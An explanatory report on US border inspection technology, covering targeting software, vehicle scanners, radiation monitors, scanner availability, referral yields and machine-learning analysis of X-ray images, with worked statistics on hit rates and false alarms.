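# Automated surveillance and inspection at borders: reliability, autonomy and the role of officers

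## What tools watch and inspect at a border, and where do officers decide?

Automated border surveillance and inspection uses sensors and software to pick out the people, vehicles and goods that a border agency wants to stop or examine. The agency may be looking for drugs, weapons, radioactive material, undeclared cash, people hidden in a vehicle, or a traveller carrying somebody else's passport. It also has to let lawful traffic, which is nearly all traffic, through at a reasonable speed. No agency has the staff to search every car, so most of the tools help it choose what to search.

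Surveillance and inspection tools do different jobs at ports of entry and on the land between them. A port of entry is an official crossing point, on a road or railway or at an airport or harbour, where people present themselves for inspection. Between ports, the first difficulty is noticing that anyone is there, because people don't present themselves. In the United States, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) is responsible for both. Sabatino (2026), the acting head of CBP's Office of Field Operations, told Congress in *Smarter Borders, Safer Nation* that the office runs 328 ports of entry with nearly 34,000 staff. CBP's Border Patrol watches the land between them.

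In the 2024 fiscal year, 98.4 million passenger vehicles, 13 million commercial vehicles and 40.3 million pedestrians entered through the 115 land ports alone, according to *Land Port Inspections* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal programmes for Congress. By Sabatino's figures, land ports accounted for about 75% of the drugs, by weight, that CBP seized at the southwest border in fiscal 2025. That share covers only the drugs officers found. The Congressional Research Service's *Non-Intrusive Inspection Equipment to Counter Illicit Drug Flows* (2025) notes that nobody has comprehensive data on what gets through, at the ports or between them.

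### The tools

Vehicle and cargo scanners use X-rays or gamma rays to make an image of the inside of a car, truck, container or railcar. CBP calls this non-intrusive inspection because nobody has to open or unload anything. The newer large machines are portals, fixed scanners that a vehicle drives through. Officers also carry density meters that they hold against a door panel or tyre, flexible scopes for looking into fuel tanks, and chemical analysers for unknown powders.

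Radiation detectors sound an alarm when something nearby gives off radiation. The source may be nuclear material or something harmless. The detectors emit no radiation themselves and make no picture.

Image-analysis software does part of the work of reading a scan. An anomaly detection algorithm marks or scores anything in the image that does not fit the expected vehicle or load, such as a package of methamphetamine or an oddly placed toolbox. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that CBP was still working towards such software and that officers read the images themselves.

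Between ports of entry, towers carry cameras and other sensors, and ground sensors detect passing people or vehicles. On an autonomous surveillance tower, software detects, classifies and tracks moving objects and alerts an agent, who decides whether to respond. Face-matching gates, such as those at airports, compare a live picture of the traveller with the passport photograph and open if the two are similar enough.

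These are only the most visible systems. CBP reported 83 uses of artificial intelligence for 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

### Choosing before arrival

Much of the selection happens before a vehicle reaches the border. For this, CBP mainly uses the Automated Targeting System, software that compares information about travellers, cargo and vehicles with law-enforcement and intelligence databases, and with rules describing patterns that CBP thinks deserve a closer look. According to the *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) from DHS, CBP's parent department, the rules draw on officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence.

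For trucks, the data come from the electronic manifest. The federal rule, eCFR's *Electronic information for truck cargo required in advance of arrival*, requires that CBP receive the cargo data either an hour or 30 minutes before the truck reaches the port, depending on the filing system. The shorter deadline is for members of a trusted-shipper programme. The required data include vehicle and container numbers, seals, weight, shipper, consignee and the place where the carrier picked up the load. A carrier may not write "freight of all kinds", and must declare 200 cartons as 200 cartons, not as ten pallets. Specific descriptions are needed to detect mismatches between a company and its usual goods.

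The targeting system scores each shipment based on this information, and officers use the scores to decide what to review first. According to DHS, the system does not score travellers but flags those whose details match a rule or a database entry, and an officer reviews the match. Staff can also place a "lookout" on a person or vehicle in TECS, the system that officers use to process travellers, so that a warning appears when either one arrives.

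One step in this process, putting a shipment on hold, can happen without an officer. DHS notes that in some places the system does this automatically once the shipment's score passes a set threshold.

It is hard to tell how much the scores determine. CBP has a standing requirement to inspect 100% of high-risk commercial vehicles and container cargo. In *Border Security*, Benedict (2026) reported to Congress on GAO's behalf that the agency had never clearly defined "high-risk" for that purpose, and that officials said they were unsure how CBP had meant to measure it. Without a definition, an outsider cannot tell what the 100% refers to.

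The collection of advance data is still expanding to other kinds of traffic. In October 2026, CBP proposed that rail carriers send details of every passenger and crew member on trains entering or leaving the country. NoticeWatch's *Advance Traveler Information for Rail* (2026) lists December 14 as the deadline for comments.

### One car

When a family drives up to a land port on the Mexican border, CBP has no manifest for them, though it may have records of their earlier crossings. The family first enters preprimary inspection, the area before the officer's booth. GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes this stage in detail.

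A car passes between radiation monitors, which may sound an alarm. When sensors register that it has entered the lane, a strobe fires and cameras photograph the front and rear. Software checks the licence plate against law-enforcement databases. The passengers hold up their passport cards, and a reader picks up the radio chips inside. No officer has made a decision yet, unless one walking the queue with a dog has already singled out the car.

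At some crossings the car also drives through an X-ray portal. In early 2025, CBP was still scanning only about 9% of passenger vehicles at the southwest border. The driver can decline by taking an opt-out lane, and port officials then decide how to inspect the car. Otherwise the image goes to a command centre, where an officer who never meets the driver looks for anomalies and sends a finding to the booth. This finding is the first human decision about the scan.

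Primary inspection takes place at the booth, where an officer examines the documents, looks at the family's faces, asks where they have been and what they are bringing, and reads the database results. If the command centre has asked for more inspection, the booth officer refers the car onward. GAO found that the officer carries out the normal inspection even if the scan showed nothing, so a clean image is not enough to admit anyone.

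Officers often match the face to the photograph by eye alone. CBP began testing face recognition in the vehicle lanes at Anzalduas, Texas, in August 2018. But in June 2024 the department's inspector general reported that CBP still had no technology in place to match travellers in vehicles, according to Biometric Update's *Inspector general finds CBP let migrants enter US with fake ID documents*. At Nogales, Arizona, auditors saw someone with fraudulent papers pass the booth in a vehicle lane, but a later secondary check caught the problem.

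The booth officer finally either releases the car or refers it to secondary inspection. A radiation alarm, a database match, a doubtful document or the officer's own suspicion can lead to a referral. A computer also randomly picks a few cars for secondary inspection after officers have cleared them, so that CBP can check how much the ordinary process misses.

In secondary inspection, officers have time to question the travellers again, bring a dog, scan the car, and use the small instruments to narrow an anomaly down to a particular door or tank before anyone drills into it. They decide at each step whether to go further, and at the end whether to let the car go. At Calexico, California, an officer reading a portal image noticed anomalies in a car in a trusted-traveller lane, which CBP reserves for people it has vetted in advance. Officers searched the car and found about 200 pounds of methamphetamine.

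Before 2020 that scan would probably not have happened. CBP kept nearly all its large scanners in secondary, so an officer had to be suspicious before a scan took place. Portals in preprimary produce the image first. Some ports have no room for them there, and according to GAO's follow-up, CBP will evaluate sites beyond the booth, where the image would arrive after the booth officer had finished.

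### One truck

A loaded truck arrives at the same port with more documentation than the car. The targeting system has already scored its shipment for risk, and an officer may have marked it for examination. CBP policy generally sends high-risk cargo to secondary inspection whatever the driver says at the booth, so the booth officer has less to decide than with the car.

GAO's 2019 audit describes an international bridge where the local bridge authority uses a machine to read each truck's licence plate before it crosses. The authority then checks whether the carrier has filed its manifest, and lets the truck cross only if it has.

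From there the truck passes radiation monitors and, at some crossings, an X-ray portal for trucks. The portal scans the cab at low energy while the driver stays inside, then scans the trailer at varying energies. CBP was scanning about 32% of commercial vehicles at the southwest border in early 2025. An officer in a command centre reads the image, while the booth officer checks the driver, the manifest and any targeting result, then releases the truck or refers it to secondary inspection. A mistaken referral is much more disruptive here than in the car lanes, because secondary inspection can mean unloading the whole trailer, which delays the carrier for hours and takes up a dock at the port.

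### Flag, rank, clear or refuse

A machine's output can affect a case in one of four ways, and the common description of the machine as something that "helps" an officer decide is too broad to distinguish them.

A tool may flag a case for an officer's attention but leave the outcome open, as a radiation alarm, a TECS lookout or a marked anomaly does. It may also rank cases, as the targeting system does with shipments, so that officers look at the most worrying ones first. If officers can examine only the top of the list, the ranking also determines which cases go unexamined.

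A tool may clear a case automatically, meaning that the case passes on the machine's result and no person examines it. A face-matching gate does this when it opens without an officer checking the match. The American vehicle lanes do not, since every driver still meets a booth officer, but the distinction could become less clear. Sabatino told Congress that CBP plans to use artificial intelligence "to reduce manual image analysis", which could mean software that ranks suspicious images first or software that removes the innocent-looking ones. In the second case, an officer would still interview the driver, but nobody would look at the vehicle's scan.

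The machine may also refuse a case. The bridge check comes close to this, because a truck without a manifest does not cross. The automatic hold on a high-scoring shipment is similar but temporary. When a passport gate stays shut, it usually sends the traveller to an officer, so it counts as a flag rather than a refusal.

Under a related American rule, the White House budget office classes an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A tool can therefore qualify even if an officer makes the final decision. Nextgov reports that the department placed 35 of its law-enforcement uses for 2025 in that class.

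### Measuring how often a tool is right

A single "accuracy" figure is close to useless at a border. If one car in a hundred carries contraband, a machine that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Four separate measures avoid the problem:

- The hit rate, *h*, is the share of real targets that the tool flags.
- The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Prevalence, *p*, is the share of all cases that are real targets.
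- Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are real targets.

The first three determine the fourth. Flagged targets make up *hp* of all traffic and flagged harmless cases make up *f*(1 − *p*), so

PPV = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 100 of 10,000 cars carry contraband, a scanner system with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 90 of those 100 cars and 990 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged cars carry contraband, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8%, or one in twelve. Raising the hit rate to 100% would lift the PPV only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would lift it to 48%.

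Only ten of the 8,920 unflagged cars carry contraband, so an officer who searched them would find almost nothing, although those ten cars carry a tenth of all the smugglers. Anyone proposing automatic clearing can truthfully say that 99.9% of the cleared cars are harmless, but 99% of all the cars were harmless before screening.

Probably fewer than one car in a hundred carries contraband. According to GAO's 2019 audit, CBP estimated from random checks that more than 99% of private vehicles complied with the law in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. The remainder includes violations of every kind, not just drug smuggling. If one car in a thousand carries contraband, the same system flags nine smugglers and 999 innocent drivers, and the PPV falls below 1%.

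The hit rate is the hardest of the four to measure in the field, because successful smuggling leaves no record. CBP tries to get around this by selecting cars at random for a standard secondary inspection and using the violations officers find to estimate how many major violations it missed. It then divides the number caught by the estimated total to get an "interception rate", which is in effect a hit rate for officers, dogs and machines combined. CBP treats the rate as sensitive, so GAO left it out of the public audit. The rate may be too high, because the estimated total excludes loads hidden well enough to escape the random inspection too.

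## How do vehicle scanners work, and how reliable are they in use?

Most large vehicle scanners send a thin, fan-shaped beam of X-rays through the vehicle to a row of detectors on the other side. The detectors record one narrow slice at a time, and a computer joins the slices into a picture as the vehicle drives through or as the machine rolls past a parked vehicle. This method, called transmission imaging, shows only how much of the beam got through at each point. For example, an engine block stops nearly all of the beam, while a seat cushion stops almost none.

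For one material and one X-ray energy, the amount that gets through follows a simple law:

I = I₀e^(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity of the beam entering the material, I is the intensity leaving it, and x is the material's thickness. The attenuation coefficient, μ, measures how strongly the material removes X-rays of a given energy from the beam. Dense materials have a high μ. Over most of the energy range that scanners use, raising the energy lowers μ, so more of the beam gets through.

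The beam weakens exponentially, so each added layer of equal thickness removes the same fraction of what remains. If one inch of a material halves the beam, four inches leave a sixteenth of it, and twelve inches leave about one part in 4,000.

A weak signal also makes the image grainy, because X-rays reach a detector as separate photons and their number varies at random by roughly its own square root. An object that removes 5% of the photons stands out where 10,000 would otherwise arrive, because it removes 500 and the random variation is only about 100. If a dense load has already cut the number to 100, the object removes five and the random variation is about ten, so the object cannot be distinguished from the grain.

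### Energy and dose

CBP rates its scanners by the thickness of steel through which they can still produce an image. GAO lists the agency's figures:

| Type of beam | Steel penetration | Main uses at land ports |
|---|---|---|
| Low-energy X-ray | 4 inches (10 cm) | Cars, buses and truck cabs |
| Medium-energy X-ray | 6 inches (15 cm) | Trucks |
| Gamma ray | 4–6 inches (10–15 cm) | Trains and a few trucks |
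| High-energy X-ray | 11–13 inches (28–33 cm) | Trucks in secondary inspection, newer train scanners |

Low-energy machines image thin or light objects better than high-energy machines do, because a high-energy beam penetrates these objects almost undiminished and leaves little contrast.

The other constraint is the dose to anyone inside the vehicle. Halving the graininess of an image takes about four times as many photons, and so about four times the dose. CBP follows the usual radiation protection rule of keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable. People can stay in the vehicle during a low-energy scan, but for a high-energy scan they generally have to get out and wait elsewhere, and CBP keeps everyone out of a zone around the machine.

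Preprimary scanning depends on this difference because a port cannot have everyone in the queue get out of their vehicles. Passenger lanes therefore have low-energy portals, and truck portals use the stronger beam only on the trailer.

### Telling materials apart

A single transmission reading cannot distinguish a thin sheet of steel from a thick stack of paper, because it gives only the product μx. Scanning at two energies gets around this. Rearranging the attenuation law gives ln(I₀/I) = μx, and dividing the low-energy result by the high-energy one gives

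μ(low)x / μ(high)x = μ(low) / μ(high)

The thickness cancels out, and the ratio that remains depends on the material.

Suppose two objects each let through 37% of the high-energy beam, so that μx is 1 for both. At the lower energy, the first lets through 30% and the second 14%. The ratio of μx at the lower energy to μx at the higher energy is then 1.2 for the first object and 2.0 for the second. The first is probably something light, such as plastic or food, and the second is probably metal, because heavy elements absorb low-energy X-rays disproportionately. High-energy cargo scanners also compare two readings, but they use a different effect, in which energetic photons turn into pairs of particles near heavy nuclei. Software usually shows the result as colour.

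Dual-energy imaging sorts materials into broad classes but cannot identify a specific substance, which is one reason officers carry chemical analysers. The beam passes through everything in its path, so where objects overlap, the ratio of absorption at the two energies reflects a mix of their materials. A second view from another angle helps to distinguish the objects. CBP had 40 medium-energy truck scanners with dual-energy imaging at its land ports in January 2025.

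Backscatter imaging uses the X-rays that bounce back, so its detectors sit on the same side of the vehicle as the source. Light elements such as carbon and oxygen scatter many X-rays for each one they absorb, which makes organic material look bright. Drugs and explosives may therefore show up more clearly than in a transmission image, where they may be faint. However, a backscatter beam cannot get through thick or dense objects, and the handheld version works through only about 2 mm of steel. CBP's passenger portals combine transmission and backscatter imaging to scan the car from above, and some sites add a scanner underneath.

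Gamma-ray scanners also measure transmission, but their photons come from a radioactive source instead of an electrically powered X-ray machine. The photons have fixed energies, and the operator can close a shutter over the source but cannot switch it off. CBP is phasing these scanners out. It still had 31 at land ports in January 2025, 25 of them on railways, where every container passes through at low speed. The high-energy X-ray scanners replacing them penetrate steel more deeply, which gives better images of dense rail freight. One was being tested at Buffalo, New York, in February 2025, and CBP had scheduled the last of the twelve to arrive in December 2029.

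### From the portal to the booth

In preprimary inspection, an officer in the command centre has to read the image and send a finding by the time the booth officer is ready to decide. Weaknesses in the equipment involved affect how well this works.

Each manufacturer's scanners need that manufacturer's software, so an officer cannot open every image on one screen. The scanners also cannot attach the officer's decision to the image. To find out how often officers read images correctly, CBP would need to combine each vehicle's image with the officer's decision and what was found in secondary inspection. When the system does not store the image and the decision together, somebody has to match them afterwards.

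CBP wants a common platform that would send images from any portal to its cloud in real time, link them to the cargo manifest and open them in a single viewer. It has pursued a shared interface since at least 2017. In January 2025 it closed its first requests for off-the-shelf products that could provide such a platform. Sabatino (2026) told Congress that officers in remote command centres were reviewing portal scans in real time, and listed integrating the systems as one of the things new funding would pay for.

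Scanners have also had compatibility problems. At the Donna crossing in Texas, CBP paired three low-energy portals with undercarriage scanners from a different manufacturer, but the two could not operate together, and CBP removed them all. Similar undercarriage scanners worked alongside the truck portals at Brownsville and Laredo, where officers still use them.

### Radiation portal monitors

A radiation portal monitor counts the radiation coming out of a vehicle. The panels beside the lane typically contain a plastic that flashes when a gamma ray strikes it, and separate detectors for neutrons. Few ordinary goods emit neutrons, but plutonium does, so a neutron alarm is more worrying than a gamma alarm.

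A radiation monitor measures the natural background when the lane is empty and sounds an alarm if the count rises too far above it as a vehicle passes. No officer takes part in that decision. If the background averages 400 counts per measuring interval, random variation is about 20 counts. An alarm threshold of 500 is five times that variation above the average, so chance alone will almost never trigger it. When the alarm sounds, there is usually something radioactive in the lane.

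The source of a radiation alarm is usually harmless. Fertiliser and bananas contain potassium, a small part of which is naturally radioactive. Ceramic tiles, granite and clay cat litter contain traces of uranium and thorium. A person who has recently had certain medical scans or treatments can set off a monitor for days or weeks. Alarms like these are often called nuisance alarms, because the detector has measured the radiation correctly. They still count as false alarms in this report, since the vehicle is harmless and an officer has to deal with it.

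Better electronics cannot remove that problem, because a truckload of tiles does give off more radiation than an empty road. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch weaker sources also stops more loads of tiles, and raising it lets both through.

When a radiation monitor raises an alarm, officers decide whether the cause is innocent. They normally send the vehicle to secondary inspection, where they may pass it through another monitor to confirm the reading and then use a handheld detector to find the source. The detector can identify the radioactive isotope from the energies of its gamma rays. If the isotope is potassium-40 and the manifest lists fertiliser, the fertiliser readily explains the alarm. If it is a medical isotope, the officer can ask the driver about recent treatment. If the explanation does not fit the reading, officers hold the vehicle and send the data to specialists.

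Stray X-rays from a portal can interfere with a radiation monitor in the next lane or further along the same one, because they are the kind of radiation that the monitor counts. For truck portals, CBP can use "blanking", which briefly pauses the monitor while the X-ray machine is operating, and vice versa. For passenger portals, officials told GAO in 2025 that only shielding and distance helped. This is probably because high-energy machines fire in short pulses, with gaps in which a monitor can count, whereas a low-energy X-ray tube usually runs continuously.

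Keeping enough distance is hard at a crowded port. The department's science directorate tested a possible fix in a factory in December 2025 and planned to begin testing it at a large southwest port by the end of 2026, according to GAO's follow-up. If it works, CBP expects to start installing it in 2028.

### How often the scanners are working

CBP judges a scanner's reliability mainly by its operational availability, the percentage of time it is ready for use, excluding preventive maintenance. In fiscal 2024 the target was 95% for each large scanner. GAO found that only 51% of them met it and that the average was 90%, or about 36 days of downtime a year, twice what the target allows. The figures cover all of CBP's large scanners, including those at seaports and Border Patrol checkpoints, so the record for land ports alone could be better or worse.

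Some breakdowns last much longer. The department's inspector general found that 166 of 361 installed large scanners had been out of order between fiscal 2019 and 2023, a few for as long as 344 days, according to *CBP Dinged on Port of Entry Inspections in OIG Report*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The summary places all 361 on the Mexican border. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's inventory, which lists 228 large scanners at land ports on both borders in early 2025, so the 361 probably include scanners at other sites.

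The inspector general also found that CBP had not accurately recorded how much the scanners were used or whether they were working. Unrecorded outages would make availability look better than it was. GAO checked the fiscal 2024 data and considered them reliable enough to describe performance, so the 90% average is more credible than older figures.

Some of the trouble came from heat, sand and wind, which caused machines that had passed their factory tests to fail on site. In September 2024 CBP added financial penalties to its maintenance contracts, and it now asks contractors to keep preprimary scanners available 96% of the time over each 30-day period, and other scanners 95%. Available scanners can still go unused. At one port that auditors visited, some truck portals stood idle because the port had too few officers to read the images.

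Availability was one of three key performance measures that CBP adopted in 2015. The second required the agency to inspect all "high-risk" commercial vehicles and containers, but CBP never clearly defined "high-risk". The third was to "maintain 100 percent inspection" of targeted containers, cargo and international mail, and officials said they did not know what that meant. CBP reported no results for the second or third measure.

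In January 2026, CBP officials told GAO that they had replaced both measures with the mean time between failures and the mean downtime. GAO reviewed the new contract terms in June and closed its recommendation as implemented.

The new measures overlap heavily with the one that CBP kept. If the time between failures means running time, then

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean downtime)

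A scanner that runs for 95 hours and then breaks down for five has an availability of 95%, as does one that runs for 1,900 hours and breaks down for 100. The first disrupts a port briefly every few days, while the second leaves a lane without its scanner for four days at a time, so the two new figures are useful. But GAO's conclusion that they will help assure CBP that the scanners "are working as intended" is true only in a mechanical sense, because none of the three measures covers whether officers reading the images find drugs.

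### How many vehicles go through a scanner

The share of vehicles scanned at the southwest border has risen since CBP began moving portals ahead of the booth:

| Date | Passenger vehicles | Commercial vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 2% | 16% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 8% | 27% |
| February 2025 | 9% | 32% |
| January 2026 | 13% | 37% |
| Target for the end of September 2026 | 40% | 70% |

CBP probably did not meet the September target, though this is unconfirmed. The passenger share rose by four percentage points in the eleven months to January 2026 and needed to rise by another 27 in the next eight. Sabatino said CBP planned to add 38 large scanners by the deadline to the 405 it already had at air, sea and land ports. In June, Hassan (2026), a US senator, asked CBP for the current shares and wrote that the agency had not answered her earlier questions about the scanners.

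The target was optimistic in any case. In CBP's scanning plan, 40% and 70% were the most that the scanners it had bought could physically scan. Reaching those shares would require the scanners to be installed, staffed and working nearly all the time.

CBP has missed similar dates before. It once expected to scan 40% of passenger vehicles and 72% of commercial ones by fiscal 2023, according to Defense Daily's *With Recent Awards, CBP On Track With NII Deployment Plans, Official Says*. In its plan for fiscal 2021, CBP projected that $520 million would be enough to reach 40% of passenger vehicles and 90% of commercial ones. A year later, it asked for about $221 million more and lowered the commercial figure to 70%.

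Installing the scanners has been harder than buying them. In fiscal 2020 CBP estimated that installing a truck portal would cost $1.3 million. By fiscal 2023 the average estimate from manufacturers was $4.1 million, almost as much as the portal itself, and in October 2024 CBP expected the remaining installations to cost between $4.2 million and $9.7 million each. Ports needed new power lines, data connections and buildings for the command centres. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that, by the inspector general's count, CBP bought 150 large scanners from 2020 through 2024 and installed 50. Another 43 were in storage, and CBP could not say what had happened to five.

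Congress told CBP to plan for scanning every vehicle at land ports by 2027. The agency estimated that it would need 434 new scanners on the two land borders, and by February 2025 it had 52 of them fully operational. Its plans left out nine passenger crossings on the Mexican border that handled 38% of that border's passenger vehicles in fiscal 2024. One of them, San Ysidro in California, handled 15.1 million, about a fifth of the border's total. If CBP scanned every passenger vehicle at the other crossings, it would still reach only 62% of that total, plus whatever it scanned in secondary inspection at the nine.

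Three of the nine crossings, including San Ysidro, have too little room for scanners ahead of the booths. CBP has considered putting scanners beyond the booths, as it does for trucks at Nogales, or rebuilding the crossings. At the Peace Bridge, near Buffalo, it put scanners on the Canadian side, but it may not be able to do the same in Mexico. CBP intends to revise its deployment plans by September 2028, after the year Congress had in mind.

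### What the referrals turn up

In fiscal 2024, preprimary scans led to almost 28,000 referrals of passenger vehicles to secondary inspection and over 15,000 of commercial vehicles. From May 2024 to May 2025, CBP counted 48 seizures that involved the low-energy portals used in passenger lanes and 34 that involved the truck portals. Dividing referrals by seizures gives roughly one seizure for every 580 passenger referrals and one for every 440 commercial referrals, a positive predictive value of about 0.2% in both cases.

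The scan figures suggest that the officers reading the images flag cars selectively. About 76.2 million passenger vehicles entered at the southwest border in fiscal 2024. CBP scanned 8% of them, or about 6.1 million, so the 28,000 referrals amount to roughly one scanned car in 220. Some of those scans took place in secondary inspection, so the referral rate for preprimary scans was somewhat higher, though probably still below 1%. If so, the false-alarm rate must also be below 1%, far lower than the 10% in the invented example earlier.

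The positive predictive value is low because finds are so rare. Dividing the same 6.1 million scans by 48 seizures gives about one seizure per 127,000 scans. At that frequency, even a false-alarm rate of half a percent produces hundreds of fruitless referrals for each seizure.

Moving the scanners ahead of the booth unavoidably lowered the share of flagged vehicles that carry contraband. In secondary inspection, CBP mostly scans vehicles that someone already has reason to suspect. Suppose one in 50 of those carries contraband, and that a scanner and its reader flag 90% of the vehicles with contraband and 1% of those without. About 65% of the vehicles they flag will be carrying contraband. If the same scanner and reader work just as accurately ahead of the booth, where perhaps one car in 10,000 carries contraband, that figure drops below 1%.

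Scanning can be worthwhile even when few scans lead to a seizure. The 48 passenger seizures included more than 1,100 kilograms of drugs, and the 34 commercial seizures included more than 9,400 kilograms, an average of over 250 kilograms each. A port has to weigh these results against the officers' time and the delay to hundreds of harmless drivers for each seizure.

The ratios of one in 580 and one in 440 are rough. The two periods overlap by about five months, and CBP was scanning a growing share of traffic, so there were probably more referrals in the later period than in fiscal 2024, which would make the real yield lower. "Involved" could also include cases in which a dog or a tip first led officers to suspect the driver and the scan only confirmed it, which would make the portals look more effective than they are.

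Other gaps in the figures can make the portals look less effective than they are. The calculation treats a referral as a failure if it does not end in a seizure, even if it uncovers a hidden person or an undeclared item. A fruitless referral may also have been prompted by a real anomaly, such as an oddly placed toolbox that the officer could not identify from the image.

The largest gap is the number of misses. Seizures per scan equal the share of cars carrying contraband multiplied by the share of those cars that the portals catch, and the public figures give only the product. One seizure per 127,000 scans could mean that one car in 100,000 was carrying contraband and the portals caught 79% of such cars, or that one in 10,000 was carrying it and the portals caught 8%. CBP's estimates of interception rates, based on random inspections, could narrow the range, but they are not public.

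## What do algorithms do with scan images?

A scan reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. An algorithm can turn those numbers into a label for the whole image (such as "empty"), a score, or a box around something that may need a closer look. Developers train most of these algorithms either on examples of the things an agency wants to find or on ordinary traffic so that anything unusual stands out.

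### Training on known targets

To make a detector for handguns, developers collect scans with and without handguns. People draw a box around each gun and label it. The detector is usually a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that use millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random, so the network's first boxes are random too. The training program runs a batch of images through the network, calculates how far its boxes and labels differ from the human ones, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this many thousands of times.

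Developers hold back some labelled images for testing, because a network with so many weights can memorise its training images and still fail on new ones. The finished detector proposes boxes on each scan and gives each box a label and a score between 0 and 1. The officer sees only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold.

The detector identifies an object and its location, such as a gun in one corner of the boot, so an officer can check the result quickly. But it is limited to the targets and hiding places in its training images. A handgun detector will not flag fentanyl, and a detector for methamphetamine in door panels may miss the same packages in a fuel tank, where the metal and liquid around them change how they look.

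### Training on ordinary traffic

Developers can build an anomaly detector without any pictures of contraband. In one common design, called an autoencoder, a neural network compresses each scan into a short summary and then redraws the scan from the summary alone. Developers train it only on scans of ordinary vehicles, so it becomes good at redrawing seats, engines and empty door panels. If a door panel contains packages, the network tends to redraw it as empty, and the software measures the difference between the scan and the redrawn version.

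If xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the scan and yᵢ is its brightness in the redrawn version, a simple anomaly score for a region of n pixels is

score = [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n

Squaring makes a few large differences count for more than many small ones. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 100. If grain puts every pixel off by 2, the score is 4. If a package also makes a tenth of the region 30 points darker than the redrawn version, the score rises to about 94.

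Developers can set the false-alarm rate of such a detector using only ordinary scans. For example, they can run 10,000 ordinary scans through the detector and set the threshold at the score that only 100 of them exceed, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. They still need scans of real or staged contraband to measure the hit rate.

The method's weakness is that most unusual things are legal, so a wheelchair, a spare gearbox or a home-made camper interior can score highly. Contraband may score low if it has the shape and density of ordinary goods and is placed where such goods belong.

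Customs agencies use algorithms both to recognise specific items and to detect anomalies. By July 2023, Dutch Customs had trained some algorithms to recognise pills in post and parcels, and others to find drug-related anomalies in refrigerated shipping containers, according to its *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023). Refrigerated containers probably suit anomaly detection because their cooling machinery follows a few standard layouts, so an extra package inside the machinery stands out.

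### Empty trailers and manifests

Algorithms can usefully answer much narrower questions than "is there anything wrong here?" Indian Customs recommends that an agency first choose its priority, such as misdeclared goods, concealment or one particular object, and then look for a suitable model, according to *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* in the World Customs Organization's WCO News.

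Confirming that a trailer is empty is about the easiest of these tasks. Empty trailers look much alike, many cross every day, and the carrier's declaration provides a provisional label for each image. CBP chose this task as an early project. An "empty" result applies only to the cargo space, so finding drugs inside a hollow floor, a tyre or the cab would need a separate check.

Comparing the image with the manifest is harder. John Wagner, a retired CBP official, described the idea at a December 2024 panel, recorded in the Homeland Security and Defense Forum podcast *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Non-Intrusive Inspection*. If a manifest lists 20 washing machines, software could compare the scan with how 20 washing machines normally look, which is a repeated pattern of drums and motors. A stack of square bricks among them would not fit that pattern.

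To check a scan against the customs declaration, the software has to recognise goods as well as contraband. Dutch Customs trained one algorithm on the 300 most common goods in containers and another on six kinds of parcel contents that senders often undervalue. Once an algorithm has identified the goods in an image, a second program can compare them with the declaration.

Checking a scan against the cargo manifest is difficult when loads are mixed or goods look alike. An X-ray may not distinguish sacks of sugar from sacks of another powder of similar density. Private cars have no manifest, so the nearest substitute is to compare the scan with one of the same model, or of the same car on an earlier crossing. This could reveal an altered fuel tank or a raised floor.

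### From a score to a flag

Whatever the method, someone has to choose the score at which the software flags a vehicle. The figures below are invented but show a typical pattern. They assume that 100 out of a million vehicles carry contraband.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Smugglers flagged | Harmless vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | about 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1% | 80 | about 10,000 |
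| 0.3 | 95% | 10% | 95 | about 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 catches 30 more smugglers and flags 9,000 more harmless vehicles, or 300 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.3 catches another 15 smugglers and flags 6,000 more harmless vehicles for each one. The algorithm is the same in all three rows. A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since any algorithm can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything.

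Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a great deal at the volumes CBP expects. Sabatino told the 2024 panel that scanning 40% of passenger vehicles would produce about 29 million scans, so each percentage point of false alarms would mean about 290,000 flagged cars. Officers reading images in fiscal 2024 referred fewer than one scanned car in 100, so software that flags 1% of harmless cars would be less selective than they are. That could still be acceptable if a flag only prompts an officer to look at the image again, which takes much less work than a secondary inspection.

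A score of 0.9, or "90%", also does not usually mean a 90% chance of contraband. Developers often train a detector on a set of images in which targets are far more common than in traffic, and the scores reflect that mix. If half the training images contained contraband and the scores were accurate for that mix, the real odds for a score *s* would be

odds of contraband = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)]

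where *p* is the prevalence in real traffic. For a score of 0.9, the first term is 9. If one vehicle in 10,000 carries contraband, the odds are about 9 to 10,000, a chance of less than 0.1%. Even a score of 0.999 would mean a chance of only about 9%. The score is still useful for deciding which vehicle to examine first, because a higher score still means a higher chance.

### Too few pictures of contraband

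CBP has millions of scans but knows of few that contain contraband. The passenger portals produced roughly one seizure per 127,000 scans, so a million random images from those lanes would include about eight that led to seizures, too few to train a reliable detector.

Scans from secondary inspection are a richer source of examples. GAO counted more than 8,400 incidents from fiscal 2020 through 2024 in which large scanners at land ports played a part in finding hidden people or contraband. But these incidents involved drugs, weapons, ammunition, cash and people, in cars, trucks and trains, on machines from several manufacturers, so there could be very few examples of any one combination, such as fentanyl in the dashboard of a car on a particular type of portal.

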